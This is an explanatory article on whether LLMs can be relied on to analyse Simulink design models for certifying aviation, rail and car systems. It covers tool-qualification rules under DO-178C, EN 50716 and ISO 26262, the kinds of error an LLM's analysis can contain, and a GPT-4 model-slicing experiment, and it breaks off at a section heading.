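# Can certification rely on language models to analyse safety-critical design models, and how is their accuracy checked?

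## Design models, certification assessors and the work given to language models

To get a safety-critical system certified, such as a flight computer, a railway signalling system or a car's braking function, a company must supply evidence that the system is acceptably safe. This company is the *applicant*. The *assessor*, a person or body independent of the design team, checks the evidence and judges whether the system meets its safety requirements. The assessor reads, among other things, the *design model*, a precise and usually executable description of how the system's software behaves. Engineers write the code from this model, or a tool generates it.

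Researchers and toolmakers have begun to hand parts of this reading to large language models (LLMs), programs that respond to text with text. Luitel, Nejati and Sabetzadeh (2024), in *Requirements-driven Slicing of Simulink Models Using LLMs*, asked ChatGPT to pick out the parts of a design model that matter for one requirement, with certification inspections in mind. Regulators are also interested in AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported demonstrations in Cologne, where the EU's aviation regulator EASA is based, of AI systems for certification. According to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees certification projects as a possible use of AI at the agency. How far an assessor can rely on such output depends mostly on whether anyone can detect its errors, which varies a lot by task.

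### A small design model

Simulink is the best-known tool for building design models, and *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) calls it the de facto standard in safety-critical industries. A Simulink model is a diagram in which each block performs one operation and lines carry signals between blocks. A computer can run the diagram step by step.

Luitel and colleagues use an example from a public benchmark by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. It is a 57-block model of an integrator, which adds up a signal over time. In one part of the model, the relevant inputs are a true-or-false signal called reset, a starting value ic, a top limit TL and a bottom limit BL. A switch block passes on ic when reset is true, and otherwise passes on the value computed by the rest of the diagram. A limiter then produces the output, yout, by leaving values between BL and TL unchanged and setting any others to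 the nearer limit.

One of the integrator's five requirements is that yout must equal ic whenever reset is true and ic lies within the limits. If the limits are −10 and 10, reset is true and ic is 4, the switch passes 4, the limiter leaves it unchanged, and yout is 4, which satisfies the requirement. If ic is 14 instead, the limiter cuts the value to 10, but the requirement doesn't apply because ic is outside the limits. A *model slice* is the part of a design model needed to decide whether the model meets a given requirement. For this requirement, the slice includes the switch and the limiter but leaves out much of the integration arithmetic.

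Other notations vary in how exact they are. SCADE, common in avionics and rail, also uses block diagrams, but its language has a strict mathematical definition and its models can be executed. SysML describes whole systems, including hardware, in diagrams of structure, requirements and behaviour. Only some of these diagrams can be executed, using tools that give them an exact meaning. One such tool is TTool, which *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) includes in its review of 34 articles. A timed automaton consists of states and transitions, with clocks that restrict when transitions can happen. Programs such as UPPAAL can simulate a timed automaton and search through its behaviours.

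### Who the assessor is

In aviation, the assessor is a public authority or someone it has delegated the work to. FAA staff check airborne software against an industry standard, DO-178C. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describe sampling as the "primary means of assessing" compliance. The reviewer selects a representative set of material and might, for instance, follow one requirement from the system level through design and code to the test results. The number of reviews depends on factors such as the criticality of the software, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience.

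Delegates make many of the findings. Some are individual engineers, for whom the FAA wrote its *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017). Others work in organisations that hold a delegation under the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). Such an organisation can be the manufacturer itself, with a separate unit that makes findings on the FAA's behalf. Delegation is shifting towards organisations. The FAA considers them more efficient to manage than many individuals, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) by NATA, a US trade association. In Britain, the applicant submits a certification programme, and the CAA, the national authority, decides which items it will verify itself and how deeply, which it calls its level of involvement. EASA (2019) published criteria for making the same choice in the EU.

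Rail has two assessors with similar names. EU law requires whoever proposes a significant change to the railway to appoint an assessment body, which checks how the proposer identified and controlled the risks. The European signalling standards separately provide for an independent safety assessor. In a guidance paper for the EU's rail agency, *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, Jovicic (2022) insists that the safety assessor cannot replace the assessment body, which covers more kinds of change and must normally prove its competence to an outside authority. In *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, the consultancy Risktec calls the safety assessor's task "a higher bar" because that person gives a professional view on whether the finished product is fit for its intended use. These positions are compatible because Jovicic compares scope and accreditation, while Risktec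 compares what each assessor finally judges. Sampling is normal in rail too. The assessment body takes what Jovicic calls vertical slices, which follow the risk management from end to end in the areas of highest risk.

Carmakers and their suppliers deal with assessors largely because their contracts require it. Most contracts with electronics suppliers call for compliance with the functional safety standard ISO 26262, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* of ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. Compliance requires an accepted safety case, also known as an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. More dangerous functions also require a functional safety assessment. The standard grades danger from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest), and Kugler Maag's *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018* sets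 out the assessment rules for each grade. ASIL A needs no assessment, and for ASIL B the standard recommends one. At ASIL C and D, the product needs a positive assessment report before each release for production. An ASIL C assessor must come from a different team, and an ASIL D assessor from a different department or another company, so either may work for the company that developed the product.

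### Why an outsider reads slowly

Whoever the assessor is, someone else made the diagram. Luitel and colleagues describe the job as hard and prone to error because the assessor has to search an extensive model for the few elements that bear on a safety requirement, and nothing in the diagram marks them. Industrial models have hundreds of blocks, many of them nested inside other blocks. In Simulink, a signal can also enter a Goto block and come out of a matching From block with no line drawn between them, and even the small integrator contains such pairs. Other blocks store earlier values, so the same inputs can produce different outputs at different times, and tracing the lines is not enough to follow what these blocks do.

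Engineers can record by hand which blocks implement which requirement, but this takes a long time and they make mistakes. Even when the applicant has supplied these links, checking them is part of the assessor's job.

### From diagram to text

An LLM is a statistical program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The number of tokens it can take in at once, called the context window, is limited. It can also produce fluent text about things that do not exist, which is called hallucination. Generating text this way does not run the design model, so when an LLM predicts that yout will be 10, it has generated that number from the text unless it called a simulator.

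The diagram therefore has to be converted to text first. Simulink files already have a textual form, but it is long and full of layout details. Luitel and colleagues tried three versions. The fullest kept everything, including each block's position on the screen. The middle one dropped the layout but kept the blocks' functional settings. The barest kept little more than each block's name, type and number. Liang and Zhao wrote a converter that reduced one model from about 43,000 tokens to about 2,700. For large models, it also summarises blocks that seem irrelevant to the current task and may leave out their parameters. This makes long models manageable, but part of the analysis then happens before the LLM is asked anything, and the LLM cannot recover an important setting if the conversion drops it.

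In April 2026 MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, released a toolkit for AI agents, which are LLMs that can call other programs. Its announcement, *Simulink Agentic Toolkit*, listed seven Simulink-specific tools, including ones that give an overview of a model, read parts of it, look up parameters and run tests. MathWorks advertises that the agent reads only what it needs, at the right depth. This eases the problem of length, and the agent can run the diagram instead of only reading about it. However, the agent also chooses which parts to read, so it may leave some unread.

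### The tasks, and what could settle them

Six tasks recur. For certification, they differ in the available *oracle*, meaning any way to decide whether an output is right, such as a simulator, a formal tool or an expert's answer. The strongest kind of oracle supplies *executable ground truth*, an answer obtained by running the design model, or a formal tool on it, which can then be compared with the LLM's statement. The formal tool is usually a *model checker*, a program that explores all behaviours of a model and either confirms a property or returns a *counterexample*, a behaviour that violates it.

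| Task | Applied to the integrator | Executable ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the parts relevant to a requirement | Which blocks decide whether yout equals ic after a reset? | Yes. Cut the model down to the listed blocks, run both versions and compare. |
| Explaining behaviour | What is yout if reset is true and ic is above TL? | Yes. Run the model with those inputs. |
| Comparing the model with its specification | Does the diagram contain the limiter that the document describes? | In part. A program can look up blocks and connections, but matching loose prose to them takes a reader. |
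| Turning requirements into formal properties | Write the reset requirement as a logical formula. | In part. A model checker can test the model against the formula, but not the formula against the requirement's intent. |
| Listing hazards | What could go wrong if the limiter stops limiting? | In part. A simulation can show the effect of a listed failure. No run shows that the list is complete. |
| Judging a safety argument | Does the evidence support the claim that the integrator is safe in this aircraft? | No. People have to judge. |

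Even a "yes" in this table has limits. Simulation answers the question only for the inputs tested, which is why Luitel and colleagues call their own check partial. Model checkers cover every input but cannot handle every Simulink model, and they are least able to handle those with continuous, nonlinear mathematics.

Simulink's 2026 release already gives ordinary users a copilot that explains what a model does and answers questions about it, according to Motorindia's *MathWorks Rolls Out AI Copilots in MATLAB and Simulink*. Some of these questions can be answered without running the model. For example, Liang and Zhao's test set asks how many ammeters a model contains, which can be answered by counting blocks in the file.

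Formal properties are a harder case. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) uses properties of the form □(C(I) → C′(O)), which means that at every step, if the inputs I meet condition C, then the outputs O meet condition C′. The reset requirement fits this form, with "reset is true and BL ≤ ic ≤ TL" as C and "yout = ic" as C′. If an LLM writes < where the requirement has ≤, the formula is still well formed and the model still satisfies it, but the check leaves out the case where ic is exactly at a limit. In their review, Newcomb and Ochoa found that LLMs generally manage the syntax of formal notations but struggle with the meaning. Flammini, Nocente, Bernardeschi and colleagues also list formalising requirements among the promising uses in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI in Model-Based Engineering of Railway Systems* (2026), but worry about transparency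 and regulatory compliance.

The difficulty grows when an LLM supplies both sides of the comparison. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a car-software workflow in which generative AI extracts the system's behaviour from requirements, code and diagrams, an LLM converts written safety guidelines into formal rules, and a conventional program checks the behaviour against the rules. This check is exact and repeatable, but it tests only whether the two AI-generated outputs agree, so it would not reveal that the LLM had misinterpreted a guideline.

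Engineers can check part of a hazard analysis by *fault injection*, which means making a component of the model fail on purpose and observing the effect. If an LLM's list of hazards includes "limiter stuck open", a simulation will show how yout responds. A safety argument is harder to check. Individual facts in it may be checkable, but whether together they show that the system is "acceptably safe" is a judgement that can only be checked against other people's judgement.

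Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, sort LLM uses in safety engineering somewhat differently, by how much autonomy the LLM has, how much damage a mistake could do, and how observable the resulting artefact is. Observability comes closest to the assessor's problem, because some mistakes are much easier to see than others.

### How an analysis can be wrong

Suppose the assessor asks which blocks matter for the reset requirement and why the design model meets it. An LLM can list a block that has no influence on yout after a reset (*irrelevant inclusion*). It can also make a *false statement about behaviour*, such as that the limiter comes before the switch, or cite a block number or clause that does not exist (*invented reference*). Liang and Zhao say LLMs are known to invent blocks in Simulink work.

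*Vacuous satisfaction* is subtler. A requirement of the form "if P then Q" holds automatically when P never occurs. In a slice of the integrator where reset is always false, the condition "reset is true and ic is within the limits" is never met, so the requirement passes on every run without the test checking Q. Luitel and colleagues point out that an empty slice passes in the same way, and they count such passes as errors.

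The remaining kind of error is the *omission*, where the analysis leaves out something relevant. It is the hardest for an assessor to notice because the other checks all start from something the LLM wrote. An assessor can look up an invented block number, or test a false claim about yout in the simulator and guard against a vacuous pass by checking that P occurs at least once. If the LLM lists ten of the integrator's 57 blocks, the assessor can find irrelevant inclusions by examining those ten, but has to examine the other 47 to find omissions, which is the search the LLM was supposed to save. A simulation can at least show that a block list is missing something, when the cut-down model behaves differently from the full one, but a hazard list has no full version to run.

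The LLM's omissions are harder to catch if assessors use its list to choose which blocks to sample, because they then never inspect an omitted block. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept what a machine reports or leaves out without enough checking, also makes omissions harder to catch.

Rail practice addresses the same problem in human work. Jovicic argues that "hazards can be controlled only if they are identified", so the assessment body must check closely whether the proposer's method systematically finds all reasonably foreseeable hazards. Assessors can check the method of a structured workshop that goes through every function and interface in turn. A bare list from an LLM has no such method to inspect, unless the applicant builds one around it. The alternative is to establish beforehand that the tool can be trusted not to miss hazards. This is part of *tool qualification*,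 the evidence that certification rules demand before anyone may rely on a tool's output without checking it.

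## What certification rules require of a tool's output

Aviation, rail and car standards share the principle that a company must *qualify* a tool when the tool's output replaces or reduces an activity the standard requires and nobody verifies that output. If somebody does verify it, the company may use almost any tool, including an LLM. So the same LLM can need no qualification in one part of a project and be nearly impossible to qualify in another, depending on which work the engineers stop doing because of it.

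The standards word this differently. In aviation, DO-178C requires a qualified tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a maker of test tools. ISO 26262 applies its tool clause when a required activity relies on the tool working correctly and nobody examines the relevant output. The rail standard EN 50128 aims to ensure that a technical or organisational measure outside the tool catches any tool failure that could affect safety.

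### Aviation: DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-331

DO-178C gives airborne software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effect would be minor. Each level has objectives that the applicant must meet, such as showing that the design complies with the requirements. Section 12.2 of the standard determines whether a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify it.

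*FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) starts the procedure with two cases in which a tool needs no qualification. It comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, and has no official force. In the first case, the applicant doesn't use the tool to meet any objective. In the second, the applicant verifies the tool's output independently. If the tool can only miss errors, this verification must also confirm the activity that the tool took over. That condition matters for an LLM that searches a design model, because an engineer who only confirms that the listed blocks are relevant has not repeated the search.

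Any other tool falls under one of three criteria, which *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) explains with examples. Criterion 1 covers tools that can insert an error because their output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a program that generates code from a design model. Verification tools, which can only fail to detect an error, meet criterion 2 or 3 depending on what the applicant claims. A program that checks source code against coding rules meets criterion 3 if the applicant claims only that check. A proof tool meets criterion 2 if the applicant uses its results to drop or reduce other work, such as certain tests.

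The criterion and the software level together give the *tool qualification level* (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, so that one layer can catch what another misses. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that an applicant who invokes criterion 2 effectively removes a layer, which is why the tool must then meet TQL-4 at levels A and B.

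The step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 is large for a tool that the applicant didn't build. At TQL-5 the applicant can treat the tool as a black box, writing tool operational requirements that state what the project needs from it and testing it against them in the environment where it will run. At TQL-4 the applicant also needs tool requirements that describe everything the tool can do, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool complies. The forum counts 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 76 at TQL-1, and notes that most tools are TQL-5.

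DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, adds rules for models. A design model replaces the detailed written requirements that programmers would otherwise work from, so the applicant must verify it against the higher-level requirements. Engineers do much of this by review, but DO-331 also allows simulation. EASA's guidance on using DO-178C, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires applicants to identify which review objectives they plan to meet by simulation, alone or combined with reviews, and to justify each one in detail. Reviews and analyses must cover the rest. A simulation that confirms an LLM's claim about the integrator's output can therefore replace a review only where the applicant has justified using it that way.

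### Rail: EN 50128 and EN 50716

EN 50716, published in 2023 as the successor to EN 50128, keeps the older standard's three tool classes. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor used for documents, cannot contribute to the executable code, even indirectly. T2 tools support testing or verification, so a fault in one can hide a defect but cannot create one. They include static analysers, which examine code without running it. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can end up in the executable code. A tool's class depends on what the tool does, not on how critical the software is.

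For a T2 tool, the company must justify choosing it, identify how its output could be wrong, and name measures that avoid or handle those failures. The company also needs a specification or manual that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, and it must control which version people use and justify each new one. For a T3 tool, it must also show that the output conforms to its specification or that failures in the output will be detected. On paper, T2 is less demanding than TQL-5 because it doesn't require this evidence.

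### Cars: ISO 26262 part 8

ISO 26262 combines two judgements about a tool in a particular use. *Tool impact* is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is the confidence that the surrounding process will prevent or notice the malfunction, which is high for TD1, medium for TD2 and lower for TD3.

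The result is a *tool confidence level* (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, detection grade TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. At TCL1 the company can use the tool without qualifying it. At TCL2 and TCL3 it chooses among four qualification methods: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, or development of the tool under a safety standard. At TCL3 the standard highly recommends the first two for ASIL A and B, and the last two for ASIL C and D.

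### One list of blocks, three uses

In the 57-block integrator example, the output yout must equal the starting value ic whenever reset is true and ic lies within the limits. A review engineer at the applicant's company asks an LLM to list the ten blocks that matter for this requirement. The engineer might then (a) still read the whole model, (b) read only those ten blocks, or (c) read only those ten after an independent tool has checked the list. None of the schemes has a category for LLMs, so the table applies their general wording.

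| Use | DO-178C and DO-330 | EN 50716 | ISO 26262-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Whole model | No qualification | T1, or T2 with the full reading as the countermeasure | TCL1, no qualification |
| (b) Listed blocks only | Probably criterion 2: TQL-4 at levels A and B, TQL-5 at C and D | T2, but with nothing in the review to catch omissions | TI2 with TD2 or TD3: qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 |
| (c) Listed blocks after a check | None for the LLM. The checker needs the level from (b). | T2 for both, with the checker as the LLM's countermeasure | TCL1 for the LLM if the check justifies TD1. The company classifies the checker separately. |

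Use (a) is easy to justify because the LLM does not replace any of the engineer's work. The list may draw the engineer's attention to something, but it does not reduce what they have to read. The exemption assumes that engineers who have the list still read the rest properly. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, warns that a recorded human acceptance shows who had the authority to accept an artefact, not that the artefact is correct.

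Some researchers design tools for this use. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) present a tool that proposes hazard scenarios from incident reports. They claim no certification credit for it and want experts to review every scenario before it enters the hazard log. This review can't reveal scenarios the LLM left out. However, analysts keep their usual methods of finding hazards, so an omission leaves them no worse off than before, provided they apply those methods as thoroughly as before.

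In use (b), an omission can hide a defect. Suppose the limits are −10 and 10, but a faulty limiter caps every value at 3. With reset true and ic at 4, yout is 3, which breaks the requirement. If the LLM's list leaves out the limiter, the engineer sees a switch that correctly passes on the 4 and finds nothing wrong.

The classification is arguable, but this case seems to fall under criterion 2, which covers the elimination of work that the tool does not itself perform. The LLM's list is used to justify not reading the other 47 blocks, which the LLM hasn't verified in any sense. An applicant could argue that criterion 3 is enough because the LLM only automates the search, which is part of the review. The applicant would have to agree the classification with the authority, and the choice matters a lot at levels A and B.

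Under ISO 26262, the company could argue for TD2 because later tests of the finished software might reveal the faulty limiter. Rail companies need a similar argument because EN 50716 requires a measure for each failure they identify, and omission is an obvious one.

In use (c), the checker has to be qualified instead of the LLM. DO-330 allows an applicant to verify an unqualified tool's output with a qualified one, and Pothon explains how this works for code generators. The generator needs no qualification, and TQL-5 is enough for the checker as long as the applicant claims credit only for what the checker checks. But the engineer in use (c) still skips 47 blocks, so the argument about criterion 2 applies to the checker.

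The checker must also test the right property. A program that confirms that all ten blocks exist and connect to yout would accept the list without the limiter. A program that traces every line backwards from yout would find the limiter, even through Goto and From blocks if its developer accounted for them. But it would also list every block that could ever influence yout, which may be most of the model, and it would not need an LLM. An LLM is useful here only if it finds a smaller set that is still sufficient for this requirement. Sufficiency depends on how the blocks behave, so testing it takes a simulator or a model checker.

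### Why LLMs are hard to qualify

For use (b), the applicant would have to qualify the LLM itself, and one obstacle is its variable output. DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation standard, allowed applicants to qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. DO-330 keeps this expectation. Even at TQL-5, the applicant's plan should cover, where relevant, how to ensure the tool's determinism, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020). Users can switch off an LLM's randomness, but its answers can still change on shared servers because of small rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests.

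A harder problem is that nobody can fully specify what an LLM does. It is fairly easy to write the operational requirement that the list include every block that could affect whether the design model meets a given requirement. But TQL-4 also requires a specification of all the tool's functions, and no such document exists for a program that responds to any text. Developers set an LLM's behaviour by training it on data, so there are no written rules for tracing signals that a reviewer could inspect.

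TQL-5 seems attainable because it avoids this by treating the tool as a black box, but Pothon considers complete operational requirements and representative tests to matter most at this level. Testers of a conventional tool can group inputs that it handles in the same way and test a few from each group. They have no comparable basis for grouping an LLM's inputs. An LLM might handle a limiter correctly in one diagram and miss it in another because the block has a different name.

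The applicant could instead use repeated trials to estimate how often the LLM fails. If the LLM gives an incomplete list with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a standard bound that Tan also uses. So 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A project with 500 requirements could still have five incomplete lists, and the applicant would not know which ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the applicant would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, each with a correct answer to compare against. Tan adds that such bounds hold only for a fixed configuration and under stated assumptions about sampling. For example, trials on blocks from the same few diagrams are hardly independent.

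A version change can undermine the evidence an applicant has collected about a tool. EASA expects an applicant who changes a previously qualified tool to analyse the impact, and its guidance lists a new tool version among the changes to consider. An LLM's provider can change the model without changing the product name, or alter the hidden instructions sent with each question, and an applicant who doesn't know about the change cannot analyse its impact.

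Formal tools have a milder form of this problem. *ESBMC* (2026) surveys a program verifier of the same name, which is still under active development. It lists what the verifier's developers would need before the tool could be used for DO-178C credit without independent checks: a document of intended behaviour and coverage boundaries, a verification plan, a process for reporting anomalies, and controls to keep everyone on the qualified version. Each release that changes the verifier's capabilities might require qualification again. The verifier at least has release notes and a defined function. LLM providers release new models every few months, while certifying an aircraft takes years.

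### Freezing the LLM or checking its output

A company can run a fixed copy of an LLM on its own computers, with randomness turned off and the hardware unchanged. This solves the version problem and removes most of the variability, so an assessor could repeat the analysis and get the same list. But the list may still be incomplete, because a frozen LLM that misses the limiter will miss it every time. Tan writes of tools in general that fixed versions and inputs make output repeatable, but that repeatability isn't validation, and that validation evidence alone isn't formal qualification. The frozen copy also falls behind newer models, so the company must choose between a tool it has evidence for and one that probably makes fewer mistakes.

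Putting a qualified checker after the LLM looks more promising, and it has a precedent in formal methods. Between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and researchers from the University of Iowa studied for NASA how to qualify Kind 2, a model checker. Model checkers are complicated programs. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes how the team had Kind 2 also produce a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check, and then looked at whether an applicant could qualify that program instead. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that this is feasible, though the qualification was simulated.

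Nobody has to trust Kind 2, because it supplies a certificate for its whole claim. An LLM could take its place, but a formal tool would have to prove that no block is missing from the LLM's list, since the LLM supplies no comparable certificate.

Checkers can also be wrong. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* compared MathWorks's model checker for Simulink with the simulator in 2,168 tests on ten basic block types. The two agreed in 94% of the tests with the 2020 version and 96% with the 2025 version. The disagreements came from how the model checker handles numbers that become infinite. The checker ignored runs in which this happened, so it could declare a property valid even though such a run violated it. These were artificial tests full of corner cases, so the figures aren't error rates for ordinary models. But they show why the standards require evidence about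 the checker too, and why that evidence applies to a particular version.

A correct checker can also be given the wrong formula. Tan distinguishes between whether a checker is sound for the formula it receives and whether that formula matches the written requirement. Even a perfect checker cannot detect a < that should have been ≤, so somebody has to compare the formula with the text. If the LLM wrote the formula, the formula is a second output that needs verification, and a check against it before it has been reviewed isn't independent in the sense of use (c).

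According to Pothon, using a second LLM as the checker earns no certification credit in aviation, because unqualified tools earn none, however many are combined. Pothon acknowledges that running several tools may still find errors in practice, and that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs like comparing files. Pothon's view is one consultant's reading, and the forum could not agree on a paper about the subject. ISO 26262 is more permissive, because redundancy between tools can count towards the detection grade. Redundancy helps only if the two tools fail on different inputs. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models, and highly correlated among larger and more accurate models, even from different providers.

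If an LLM writes the checker's code, DO-330 can also require the applicant to qualify the LLM. For a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the applicant must qualify any other tool that helped to build or verify it if nobody verified that other tool's output, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms. This rule doesn't apply at TQL-5.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (July 2026) describes how use (c) could work in practice for data in the European train control system. An LLM plans the work, a formal tool accepts or rejects each of its proposals, and an engineer confirms the result. A log records each proposal with the tool's verdict and would be the basic evidence for tool qualification under EN 50716. The remaining risks listed in the paper include wrong rules that let errors through, drift in the LLM's capabilities, and kinds of mistakes that no formal rule covers. The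 last of these is the omission problem again, except that the gaps are now in the set of rules instead of the LLM's list.

### Whose tools the rules cover

An assessor who uses the same LLM is in a different position from the applicant's engineer. EASA's guidance on DO-178C applies to applicants, holders of design approvals and developers. DO-178C defines tool qualification as the process of obtaining certification credit for a tool on a specific airborne system, and the authority doesn't seek such credit. On this wording, a specialist at EASA or the FAA could use an unqualified LLM to choose which blocks to inspect without breaking any tool rule. The FAA already reviews software by sampling, so its guidelines don't require a full reading that the LLM's selection would replace.

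The rules leave this gap because the applicant must meet every objective regardless of what the authority examines, and the assessor's review is an additional check. That review is valuable because it can catch what the applicant missed, and it is much less useful if both sides use the same LLM. If the applicant's engineers skipped the faulty limiter because of an LLM's list, an assessor with the same list would skip it too. This could easily happen at a manufacturer that holds an FAA delegation and assesses software its own employees have verified. DO-330 requires precautions against a common cause of error when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one, but it has no equivalent requirement for an assessor who checks an applicant.

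In rail, the tool classes T1 to T3 apply to tools used to develop or verify the software, so they do not cover tools that assessors use for their own reading. Assessment bodies are normally accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, which requires them to ensure that the software they use in inspections is adequate for the purpose. The standard has no scale like T1 to T3, so the body and its accreditor decide what counts as adequate for an LLM.

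ISO 26262 is ambiguous about whether its tool clause applies to an LLM used by a functional safety assessor. The standard requires the assessment at the higher ASILs, so a literal reader could apply the clause to tools used for it. But the clause is about tools used to develop the product, and it would be unusual to read it as covering the assessor's tools. A company could settle the matter in its contract with the assessor.

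### AI on board and AI in the review

Most of the new regulatory work on AI in aviation concerns systems that people use in operations, such as a cockpit assistant or a neural network in the aircraft. ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that was still a draft in October 2026 according to Tan, describes how to develop machine-learning components for such products. An LLM that reads a design model on the ground never becomes part of the product, and for now it falls under tool rules written before LLMs existed.

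EASA's plans may eventually cover both. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed AI regulations, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to AI systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is to adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. The rulemaking task covers the use of AI across regulated aviation activities, a scope broad enough to include a manufacturer's design office, but whether it covers an LLM used in model review would depend on the area-specific rules.

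The June 2026 issue of EASA's concept paper on AI added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and a Level 3 for advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Level 1 already covered assistance to humans, and Level 2 covered teams of humans and AI. Mascia and colleagues place their hazard tool in Level 1A, the lowest category, because experts review everything it produces. They think formal acceptance would still require trials on real certification programmes, defined operating conditions for the LLM, and monitoring for drift and hallucination. By the same reasoning, an LLM in use (a) would also fall in Level 1A, but use (b) gives it an influence over the review that this category doesn't really describe.

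At its AI Days in September 2026, EASA also showed AI made for certification work. Xcert AI, an assistant for engineers working through certification and compliance requirements, was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 submissions to the agency's "AI Olympics". The conference audience voted on the medals, so being a finalist is a sign of the agency's interest but has no bearing on whether an applicant may rely on the tool's output.

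The FAA has said less. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told an industry meeting in Washington on 19 November 2026 that the agency was exploring AI for certifying new aviation technology, which Daleo reports could include electric air taxis. Bedford described only one new capability as already "operationalized", a system that helped the agency follow a SpaceX test flight. That system monitors traffic and does not assess whether a design meets its requirements.

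## Running the model: an experiment on slices made by GPT-4

An engineer who reads only the blocks on an LLM's list needs evidence that those blocks are enough to decide whether the design model meets the requirement. In 2024 Luitel and colleagues tried to get this evidence by simulation. They had GPT-4 list the relevant blocks of the integrator, turned each list into a small working Simulink model, and ran it on the same inputs as the full diagram. The scores are now mostly of historical interest, because much better LLMs have replaced GPT-4 and the team evaluated it on only one design model. But the method works with any LLM and doesn't require correct block lists to be written in advance.

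### From the diagram to a runnable slice

*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, by Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, describes the integrator as a flight software utility. At each step in normal operation, it averages the current and previous inputs, multiplies the average by the length of the step, and adds the result to a running total.

Besides the reset requirement, the benchmark has a requirement about ordinary integration. With a constant input of 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the output must be within 0.1 of 10 after 10 seconds. A slice for this requirement must include the blocks that store earlier values, which a slice for the reset requirement can leave out.

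Luitel and colleagues first converted the diagram to text at their three levels of detail (everything, everything except the layout, or little more than names, types and numbers). They put the text into a prompt that began with a textbook definition of slicing and included one requirement and an instruction to answer with a list of block numbers. They used three versions of the prompt. The *zero-shot* version had no example. The *N-shot* version included an example from another benchmark model, a 95-block controller, with one of its requirements and the correct block list. The *chain-of-thought* version also included the reasoning behind the correct list.

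Three levels of detail and three prompts make nine configurations. The team ran each configuration three times on each of the integrator's five requirements, which gave 135 lists. They left GPT-4's randomness at its default setting because an LLM with little randomness tends to repeat its answer, including any omission. After seeing that the three lists for a requirement tended to complement each other, they also merged each set of three into one, which added 45 lists for a total of 180. Merging helps only if the answers vary, so a company that freezes an LLM and switches off its randomness to make the output repeatable would lose this benefit.

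A list of blocks can't run by itself, so a conventional program had to repair it. In the paper's example for the reset requirement, the list had seven blocks, including the switch and the limiter. Two were Goto blocks, so the program added the matching From blocks. It could also add the model's input and output ports. Three inputs inside the slice, including one at the switch, were still unconnected, so the program attached a constant to each. To choose the values, it ran the full diagram once on a randomly selected test input and recorded the signal at each point.

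A constant can replace the whole integration calculation in the slice for the reset requirement, because the switch doesn't use that calculation when reset is true. But a constant in the wrong place would make the slice for the ten-second requirement incorrect. For example, if 3 replaced the stored total, every step would start from 3 and the output would stay at about 3.1.

All 180 slices compiled and ran. That is a credit to the repair program and doesn't show that GPT-4 had found the right blocks.

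### Turning a requirement into a number

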